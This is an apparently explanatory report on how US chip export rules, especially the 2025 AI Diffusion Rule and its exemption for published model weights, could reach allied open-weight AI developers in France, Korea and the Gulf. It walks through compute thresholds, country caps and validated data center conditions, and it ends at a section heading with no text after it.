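# US chip export leverage over allied open-weight AI developers and the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights

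## How US export rules reach chips in other countries

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, and most laboratories outside China that train large AI models depend on them. Suppose a laboratory in Paris, Seoul or Abu Dhabi trains a model on chips from Nvidia, which designs most of them, and wants to put the model online for anyone to download. Could the US government use its control over chip exports to stop the release?

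In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It rationed advanced chips by country and put export controls on the largest closed models, but exempted published models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026. Most of the underlying law predates the rule and remains in force.

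### Open and closed weights

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights (US regulations call them parameters). Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models put the file online for anyone to download, while developers of closed-weight models keep it on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

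A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend an account, repair a flaw or take the model offline. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that other people hold, and it usually does not know who those people are. Early in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Somebody posted the file publicly within about a week, and takedown requests did not get the copies back. People who download a model can also train it further, at a tiny fraction of the original cost, which is often enough to remove its trained refusal to help with, say, a cyberattack.

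Safety researchers and governments therefore treat the decision to release a model's weights as separate from the decision to train it. If testers overlook a dangerous capability in a closed model, the developer can still act when someone finds it, but in a published model the capability stays available for good. This is why there is interest in release limits, which allow a developer to publish weights only after a test, a delay or an approval, or prohibit publication entirely.

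A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model cannot lose it to a price rise or a foreign government's order, which is a large part of why countries other than the US and China like open weights. Publishing another model also adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available, though this is hard to check.

The developers discussed here are based in countries that are US allies or partners and buy US-controlled chips. They include Mistral AI in France, Cohere in Canada, Sakana AI in Japan, and LG, Naver, SK Telecom and Upstage in South Korea. In the Gulf, the main ones are the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, both in Abu Dhabi, and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

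### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern US exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." Anything located in the United States is, as is anything of US origin anywhere in the world. A chip from a factory in Taiwan fits neither description, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule instead.

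BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the rule, including one for Russia and Belarus, one for supercomputers and one for companies on a US blacklist. The version for advanced computing covers a chip only if it meets both a product test and a destination test.

A chip can meet the product test in two ways. First, it may be the direct product of certain listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as controlled know-how for designing and making electronics. Second, it may be made in a plant where some "major component" is a direct product of listed US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, regardless of which country it comes from. In both cases, the finished item must also belong to one of the advanced chip or computer categories.

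An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip for training AI models, meets the product test. Engineers in California design it with American software, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in plants that rely on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the chip's layers. An equally powerful chip from a French or Korean startup would also meet the test if TSMC made it in the same plant, so buying from a non-American supplier does not by itself put a laboratory outside US export rules.

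The destination test used to be the narrow part of the rule. In the version that BIS last updated in November 2024, the rule applied only if a party to the sale had "knowledge" that the chip was going to a country on certain lists, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. A chip sent from Taiwan to a French company in France was not covered. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the test to every destination, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explained at the time. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it repealed most of the rest in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats the retention as a major development in its own right. The worldwide scope is one of the few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule to survive, and it gives Washington jurisdiction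 over chips in allied countries.

US jurisdiction over a chip does not extend to what the chip computes. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a second foreign direct product rule, which covered the weights of very large closed models that developers abroad had trained on controlled chips. BIS deleted it along with the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

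### Measuring chips and models

Once an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter has to classify it. BIS gives each kind of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. (The deleted number for model weights was 4E091.)

Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to ArentFox Schiff, the top category, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800. It starts at 1,600 for chips with a "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of 5.92 or more. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 16,000, which is more than three times the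 main threshold.

BIS also measures a data center by adding up the TPP of its chips. The November 2026 rule includes a threshold of 12 million. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. The leading laboratories train on much larger clusters, with tens of thousands of chips or more.

TPP describes how fast a chip can work. The size of a model's training run has a unit of its own, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the training. For the usual kind of language model a good estimate is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes

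6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10^26 training operations. A run of that size would take more than nine months on 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, while a run about one-eleventh that size would take about 26 days. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore limit who trains at that scale. It has much less control over publication, because uploading the finished weights takes almost no computing.

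### Who needs a license

The present license requirements grew out of two rules aimed at China. On October 7, 2022, BIS created classifications for advanced chips and computers containing them, along with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS said it wanted to slow China's military modernization and surveillance, and named AI models trained on such chips as one means of pursuing both. A year later BIS (2023) simplified the technical criteria and extended the chip controls from China to a longer list of countries that left out close partners. It also took into account where a buyer was headquartered, so that a Chinese company could not escape the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in another country. License applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while most applications for the other listed countries faced a presumption of approval.

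Today a chip can require a license solely because of where it is going, who will have it or what they will do with it.

Destination comes first. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which nobody may ship these chips without a license, with some exemptions. Five of them are new: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on to others. (That rule also writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.)

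A chip export can require a license because of its end user, regardless of the destination country. Exporters need a license to supply chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company installs them in Frankfurt. BIS can also require a license for exports to a particular foreign company by adding it to the Entity List.

The November 2026 rule made its biggest change to end-use controls. An exporter now needs a license for a data center anywhere in the world that will give companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The requirement continues to apply after delivery. If an operator switches to a restricted use years later, BIS regards the change as a "transfer (in-country)". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the license requirement then falls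 on whoever possesses the hardware, even if that company had no part in importing it.

A French company buying H100s for its own use in Paris needs no US license, and neither does a Korean company in Seoul. Their chips are subject to the EAR, but at present the EAR require little more than keeping the chips away from restricted countries, companies and uses. In Abu Dhabi, most transfers do need a license. According to Legal 500, license applications for the United Arab Emirates carry a presumption of approval, and transfers are exempt if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved companies.

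US export rules reach a laboratory less directly when it rents computing than when it owns chips. BIS used to advise that providing computational capacity was a service outside the EAR, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for customers from D:5 countries and Macau. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for all of this change, since BIS itself had lobbied for a bill on remote access that Congress has not passed. When a Korean laboratory rents from a Korean cloud company, duties under US law still fall first on the cloud company.

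### Exceptions, licenses and conditions

An exporter can ship without applying for an otherwise required license if the shipment meets the terms of a license exception, a standing permission that BIS writes into the regulations. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers certain weaker chips for China if the exporter notifies BIS 25 days in advance and BIS agrees. Another lets companies in most countries receive controlled chips in order to develop, produce or store such chips themselves, but not to train models. Morrison Foerster lists this exception among the surviving provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule.

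If no license exception covers an export, the exporter must apply to BIS for a license. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Breaking a condition violates the EAR, just as shipping without a license does. Common conditions forbid resale, restrict who may use the equipment, or require security measures and regular reports.

A US chip license can govern how a foreign buyer runs part of its business, as recent policy on China shows. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a close relative of the H100, to Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. According to the law firm Pillsbury, chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) tied approval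 to terms that include a cap on volume and screening of the buyer's own customers.

Outsiders rarely see the terms of an individual license. When a commenter on the 2022 controls asked for statistics that would include licenses "issued with restrictive conditions", BIS answered that the law generally requires it to keep certain licensing information confidential. If BIS wrote a term about model releases into a chip license, the public might learn of it only from the buyer or a leak.

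BIS would have to impose a limit on releasing model weights as a condition of an export license. Most chip shipments to Abu Dhabi already require a license, so BIS could at least try to add the limit there, subject to what US law says about publication. For Paris and Seoul, the US government would first have to create a license requirement, which would be a hostile step toward an ally but could happen fast. BIS filed the November 2026 rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday, with public comments to follow. The same rule allows BIS to notify individual companies that they need a license to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. A new requirement for either city would mainly affect future shipments, since chips already installed in laboratories would keep running.

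## How the January 2025 rule rationed chips by country

A French or Korean company needs no US license today to buy AI chips for its own use. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have needed a license or a standing exception with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send the most powerful chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement to different degrees for different buyers.

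The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply, but BIS abandoned it two days before that deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Exporters therefore never had to comply with the caps, but they are still the most detailed scheme the US government has published for deciding how much AI computing power other countries may buy, and on what terms.

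### Three groups of countries

The worldwide requirement covered chips in category 3A090.a and the computers that contain them. Its effect on a buyer depended mainly on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

Companies from the United States and 18 close allies had the easiest access to chips. Twelve of the allies were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken steps against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers) and because their business environment would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not publish an assessment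 of any individual country.

The rule left the existing presumption of denial in place for Macau, the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, and companies based in any of them.

Every other country fell between these two groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120.

Open-weight AI developers were based both in the close allies the rule favored and in the countries it capped. Mistral AI in France, Cohere in Canada, Sakana AI in Japan and the South Korean developers were in favored countries. The capped countries included the United Arab Emirates, home of the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence; Saudi Arabia, where Humain was launched in May 2025; and Israel, home of AI21 Labs. The rule also capped Singapore, whose national AI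 program publishes models for Southeast Asian languages; India, where Sarvam AI has released open models; and Switzerland, whose two federal institutes of technology and national supercomputing center released an open-weight model, Apertus, in September 2025.

### The exception for close allies

A company in a close-ally country could receive chips without a license under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The company had to be located in one of the listed countries, and its headquarters and ultimate parent also had to be in listed countries. Mistral would have qualified, but the Paris subsidiary of an Emirati company would have had to get chips another way.

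In return, the owner of the chips signed a one-time certification before the first shipment. The owner promised that, without BIS's permission, it would not pass the chips on to any company based outside the listed countries, supply them for any use or user that US export law prohibits, or rent them to outsiders for training a model large enough to fall under the rule's separate control on closed weights. The exporter had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, which is about 16,000 H100s.

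The certification did not restrict what buyers did with their own models, so a laboratory in Paris or Seoul could train a model of any size and publish it. But for the first time, chip buyers in those cities had to accept BIS's terms to avoid applying for a license. To add another term, such as one on publication, BIS would have had to amend the exception, and it had issued the whole rule without first asking for public comment.

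### Small orders

A university or startup in a capped country could buy a limited number of chips each year without a license. The low-volume exception allowed up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year. With the H100's TPP at 15,840, the yearly limit comes to

26,900,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

A buyer that used the full exception every year from 2025 to 2027 would have ended with about 5,100 H100s. Ordering through subsidiaries would not have raised the limit, because BIS added together all shipments to the same ultimate parent. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was under the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

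Low-volume chip orders did not count against a country's cap. BIS said these quantities were well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

### The cap on a country

For larger orders the exporter had to apply for a license, and here the cap came in. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP. After that it would refuse. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

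790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

BIS set the cap in computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips of newer, more powerful models. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have covered only about 22,000 of them, compared with 50,000 H100s. Fifty thousand H100s is a lot of hardware for one laboratory, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months, but a whole country would have had to share the cap, with banks, telecom companies and cloud providers applying alongside AI developers. BIS counted chips against the cap when it licensed them, so one large early order could have left little for later applicants.

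Every country in the group had the same cap, whatever its size, so India and Iceland would each have been capped at 50,000 H100s. Chips already in a country before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and chips stopped counting if they were later lost, broken or resold.

A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. BIS planned to list the countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when it published the rule.

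### Validated data center operators

Companies that BIS approved in advance as validated end users had the most generous route to chips. They could receive chips without a license for each shipment, and those chips did not count against the country's cap. BIS had created this status for data centers in October 2024, and the January rule split it into universal and national versions.

Universal status was for companies, such as large American cloud providers, based in the United States or a close-ally country. One authorization let a company build data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, but at least 75 percent of its computing power had to stay in the United States and the close-ally countries, and no more than 7 percent could go to any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the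 equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 each in the UAE and India, but no more than 250,000 in all the capped countries together.

Companies from the capped countries were also eligible for national status. An operator needed a separate authorization for each country and could own chips there up to a limit that rose over time.

| Period | Limit per company per country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
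|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| Q4 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The limits convert to nearly round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose them in H100s and then translated them into TPP. BIS said it set the limits to keep these operators about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

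Several operators could hold national status in the same country, each with its own limit. Two of them in the UAE could have owned 640,000 H100s between them by 2027, while all buyers there without validated status shared a cap of 50,000. The country cap therefore limited the UAE as a whole much less than it limited companies there that had not accepted BIS's terms. BIS said that one purpose of the caps was to encourage companies to qualify for validated status.

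The guidelines also made national status depend on an arrangement between the operator's government and the United States, though elsewhere in the rule BIS wrote only that it might ask for government assurances. If either government ended the arrangement, the operator could lose its status.

A laboratory without its own chips could also rent computing power. The rule let validated operators rent it to customers from capped countries for running models, or for training models below the threshold of the weights control.

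### What a validated operator had to promise

The duties of a validated operator fill about three dense pages of the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. Most of these duties were meant to keep chips and controlled weights from reaching China or another embargoed country.

For physical security, server rooms could have no windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, a secure chain of custody during shipping, and a way to wipe and dispose of old chips. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the chips to a nearby secure server and back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick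 reply shows that the chips cannot be far away.

For computer security, the data center had to meet the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside auditor had to confirm this every year. Controlled model weights needed further protection. The operator had to store them on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. Where someone could extract the full weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For weights that fill one terabyte, the six-month mark corresponds to

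10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second,

which is far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

The operator had to screen everyone with unescorted access to the data center and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. The operator itself could have no ties to those countries' militaries. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries, which in practice meant removing suppliers such as Huawei. Meeting this requirement could have been expensive in the Gulf, where Chinese companies have supplied much of the telecom equipment. The operator also had to follow US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as though it were an American company.

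Operators had to report to BIS twice a year on the advanced chips at each site, and national operators also had to supply a list of their customers. All operators had to keep records for five years and let US officials inspect them on site. An operator that broke its promises could lose its status and face penalties, and BIS could refuse it further chips.

### Why the promises did not reach publication

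These terms covered even a foreign company's staff, suppliers and investments, but they did not give BIS a say over whether a developer published a model. BIS ended the guidelines with an exemption under which none of their provisions could "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code." An operator in Abu Dhabi would have broken its agreement with BIS if it had let a thief copy controlled weights, but not if the developer had put the same weights online for everyone.

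For very large models, the exemption is a little weaker than it looks. Validated operators needed BIS's permission to train, outside the close-ally countries, any model covered by the weights control, and a model is unpublished during training even if its developer intends to publish it. The exemption let the developer upload the finished weights, but the guidelines left open whether an operator in a capped country could train the model.

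BIS also kept the power to add terms for national operators. It promised to grant the original applications of those seeking universal status without any requirement beyond the published guidelines, but applicants for national status might face "other requirements", depending on the risks that BIS saw in their location. The exemption applied to the provisions of the guidelines, so it arguably would not have covered a separately negotiated term on publishing weights. There is no sign that BIS planned such a term, which would have fit poorly with a rule that deliberately left published models alone. But the Technology Innovation Institute, unlike Mistral, would have depended on operators with whom BIS could have raised the subject.

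### First reactions

BIS justified the caps mainly by the risk of diversion. Chinese companies, it wrote, had used foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not import directly. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where the chips went and attach conditions to risky sales. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, gave a broader aim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), where he said the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". That aim, unlike the risk of diversion alone, explains the limits on validated operators, who had already satisfied BIS that their chips were secure.

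Nvidia objected the same day. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule misguided and said it would squander America's technological lead without making the country safer. He complained that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The gaming complaint was his weakest, since BIS had extended an existing license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers to every country outside Macau and Group D:5. His complaint about the process was stronger, because BIS invited comments only after it had issued the rule, as the law allows for export controls. The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) showed 67 comments by mid-May. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, because the caps would have limited its sales in most of the world.

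BIS included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members on the list, leaving off Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and 13 others. The European Commission protested on their behalf. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade, said they were concerned about US restrictions on access for selected member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, posed no security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits.

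The difference in treatment would have been awkward for the EU, which has a single market. A German company could have filled a data center in Leipzig without a license, but it would have needed validated status or a license for a large one across the border in Wrocław, Poland. Moving chips there from Leipzig without BIS's permission could have broken US law.

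## Why the rule controlled closed weights and exempted published ones

The caps on chips limited where developers could train the largest models, but they did not restrict the export of a finished model, which its owner can copy to another country in hours. BIS therefore used the AI Diffusion Rule to control model weights as well. This control covered only closed models above a certain size, and developers could publish a model of any size without a license.

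The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's design and supporting code, and rivals can work out much of what they hold back. Producing the weights, however, takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Controls on chips alone would not have stopped a country from buying or stealing weights trained on chips it could not buy.

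### What the control covered

BIS classified the new item as ECCN 4E091 and defined it as the parameters (any values learned in training) of a model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. The count included the main training run and all later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples), but not collecting and preparing the data.

A technical note to 4E091 sets out the counting method, which is also where the estimate of six operations per parameter per token comes from. Take a simple network layer with N parameters. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which makes 2N operations. To learn from the result, it works backward through the layer, which takes another 4N. For D pieces of data the total is

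(2N + 4N) × D = 6ND operations.

The count depends on the model and the data, so a developer could not lower it by using better chips.

A developer might have tried to stay under the threshold by having a large model write text and then training a smaller model on it. BIS anticipated this. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished text from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent writing that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, its whole training run counted too. Suppose a laboratory trains a closed model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses its output for half the training of a second model, which takes 3 × 10^25. Neither run reaches the threshold alone, but the second model counts as at least

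8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations,

and falls under the control. If the laboratory had published the first model, that model's training run would not have counted. A laboratory that trained on the output of another company's closed model would have had a practical problem, because it might not have known how much computing the other company had used.

BIS treated training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. Technical experts in the government agreed that the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, would make activities that threatened US security significantly easier.

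### Who could receive the weights

A developer needed a license to export controlled weights to any country, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS would presume denial if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the 18 close allies. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that it would presume approval for recipients in close-ally countries, but elsewhere in the introduction it wrote that it would presume denial for every application. The regulation itself contains only the presumption of denial. The inconsistency would have mattered little, because close allies usually qualified for a license exception.

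BIS was this strict because a single stolen copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do.

The license exception was Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the same one that covered chips for close allies. A company located and headquartered in those countries could receive controlled weights without a license or the certification that BIS required from chip buyers. It could also store the weights in other countries, except Macau and embargoed countries, if the data center met BIS's standards for cybersecurity, physical security and personnel security. US export law can require a license before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. BIS waived that requirement for permanent staff of companies from the listed countries, so a laboratory headquartered in Paris could have let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work on controlled weights.

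The control did not restrict use of a model over the internet. A bank in Abu Dhabi could have sent requests to a controlled model running in Paris, since it would have received only the answers.

### Models trained abroad

A model trained in France by a French company is neither in the United States nor of US origin. BIS claimed jurisdiction over such models through a new version of the foreign direct product rule.

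BIS extended the reasoning behind the version for chips. It treated a data center as a plant, its advanced chips as major components of the plant, and the weights as the plant's product. If the chips were subject to the EAR and the model was large enough for 4E091, the weights were subject to the EAR too.

This also worked in allied countries because the rule's jurisdiction over chips was worldwide. BIS also said that nobody could train a model above 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers planning to train such models were using chips made with US technology.

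The weights stayed under US jurisdiction even if a developer later changed them. A model fine-tuned on uncontrolled chips, or compressed by storing each parameter with fewer bits, was still subject to the EAR.

The license exception applied to both French and American weights, so a French laboratory could have sent its model to Germany or Japan freely. But it would have needed BIS's permission to send the model to a customer in Brazil, even if no American company had taken part in the sale.

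BIS also dealt with foreign companies that train models in the United States. For example, the American subsidiary of an Emirati company could rent a cluster in Texas, train a model and receive the weights without anything crossing a border. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a warning sign, because the weights might well go on to the parent company, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the weights later left the country without a required license, the cloud company could face a charge of aiding the violation.

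### Published models and models built on them

BIS excluded from 4E091 any model whose parameters had been published, which in export law means made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting the parameters on a public website would normally qualify, but giving them only to approved researchers, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model, would not. Some open-weight licenses limit who may use the model or pass it on, and BIS did not explain how many such limits a license could include before the model no longer counted as published.

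Developers did not need a license to publish weights either. BIS wrote of allowing open weights "to be published without a license" and presented this as its general practice. Published technology was already outside the EAR, though whether BIS could legally have made an exception for AI models is a separate question.

Many companies download a published model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS left such a closed derivative uncontrolled if the additional training stayed within the higher of two limits. One was 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The other was 25 percent of the compute needed to match the most advanced published model. (BIS gave the first limit as 2 × 10^25 in its introduction, but the figure in the regulation is 2.5 × 10^25, exactly a quarter of the main threshold.)

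Few if any companies needed this allowance in January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, probably the largest published model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A company could have more than doubled that total with further training before reaching the threshold of 10^26. The allowance would have become useful once developers published models near or above the threshold.

### A threshold that rose with open releases

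BIS also exempted closed models that were no more advanced than the best published one. It reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model if a more powerful one is free to download. ArentFox Schiff described the effect as letting the scale "float upwards" with open releases.

Suppose a developer publishes the most capable open model so far, after training it with 3 × 10^26 operations. In the simple case, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. Closed models trained with 1.5 × 10^26 or 2.9 × 10^26 operations are now free of the control, while one trained with 3.5 × 10^26 remains under it. The allowance for closed derivatives rises as well:

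0.25 × 3 × 10^26 = 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

BIS based the new threshold on the number of operations that someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the published model's combined score on widely used benchmarks. This number would roughly equal the model's own training compute only if the developer had used computing about as efficiently as others could. If published methods could produce an equally good model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would rise only to 2 × 10^26, even if the developer had used more. If the developer had used secret techniques that saved a lot of computing, others might need 4 × 10^26, and the threshold would rise above the model's actual training compute. BIS added that the threshold should not decrease as algorithms improve, apparently so that a company's model would not be controlled again after someone discovered how to train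 an equally good one with less computing.

The exemption applied regardless of who had published the model. A Chinese developer's published model could therefore have raised the threshold and freed American closed models from the control. This fits BIS's reasoning, since withholding a closed model from China achieves little if China already has a better one.

In practice, a Chinese release might not have moved the threshold, because some Chinese developers trained very efficiently. DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, a few weeks before BIS issued the rule. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

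6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about one-thirtieth of 10^26, yet DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of leading closed models and described its methods in detail. Under the wording of the regulation, a model that others could match with so little computing would not raise the threshold. A closed model trained inefficiently with 1.5 × 10^26 operations could have remained controlled even though anyone could download a better one. In its introduction to the rule, BIS instead promised to exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarized the exemption in the same terms. Only the regulation has legal force, so a cautious company would have had to follow its stricter wording.

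A company could classify its own model using BIS guidance, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if those agencies published any. It could also ask BIS to decide. BIS did not specify in the rule which benchmarks counted or how to combine them, and ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find it very difficult to compare a closed model with a published one.

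### A French model before and after publication

Suppose a French-owned laboratory in Paris trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would take about four months on 50,000 H100s. No published model is nearly as capable. The weights are subject to the EAR because the laboratory trained them on US-controlled chips.

| Where the laboratory wants to send the weights | Result under the rule |
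|---|---|
| A German company in Frankfurt | No license needed |
| Its own data center in India | No license needed if the site meets the security standards |
| An American cloud company's data center in Abu Dhabi | No license needed if the site meets the security standards |
| A Polish company in Warsaw | License needed, denial presumed |
| An Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | License needed, denial presumed |
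| The Paris subsidiary of that Emirati company | License needed, denial presumed |
| A Chinese company anywhere | License needed, denial presumed |

The laboratory then posts the weights on a public website, and the control no longer applies to them. People in Warsaw, Abu Dhabi and Shanghai can download the same file that BIS would have barred the laboratory from sending them the day before.

Publication would also have helped the laboratory sell closed models. If the new release had been the most advanced published model and the threshold had risen to 2 × 10^26 operations, the laboratory could have trained a private version with up to 5 × 10^25 further operations and sold the weights in Abu Dhabi without a license. The French release would also have freed American companies' closed weights below the new threshold from the US control.

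The rule therefore gave a developer of this size with customers outside the close-ally countries a reason to publish its weights. BIS used chips as the legal basis for controlling foreign models, but only those whose developers kept the weights closed.

### BIS's reasons

BIS gave two reasons for exempting published models. The first was that it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It said that open developers had used less computing and that closed developers had kept some of their best algorithms secret.

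Second, BIS concluded that the economic and social benefits of allowing publication without a license "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". Small research groups could study a published model's safety or use it to build defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could use it for tasks that leading AI developers lacked the expertise to handle, and BIS gave foreign-language translation applications as an example. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the model for dangers. Only a closed model's developer, parties that negotiate with the developer, and thieves can use its weights, so restricting where those weights could go would inconvenience few legitimate users.

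BIS drew on a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency of the Commerce Department. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA assessed marginal risk, the danger that published weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to models.

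BIS adopted both parts of this position. It wrote that it was "not today imposing controls on open-weight models" and that the government would keep monitoring them and consider what to do if the risks grew. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) described the exemption as the government's "present assessment". But BIS did not name a capability or an amount of training compute that would make it reconsider, or set a date for a review, although it had set a numerical threshold for closed models.

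### Did the exemption defeat the control?

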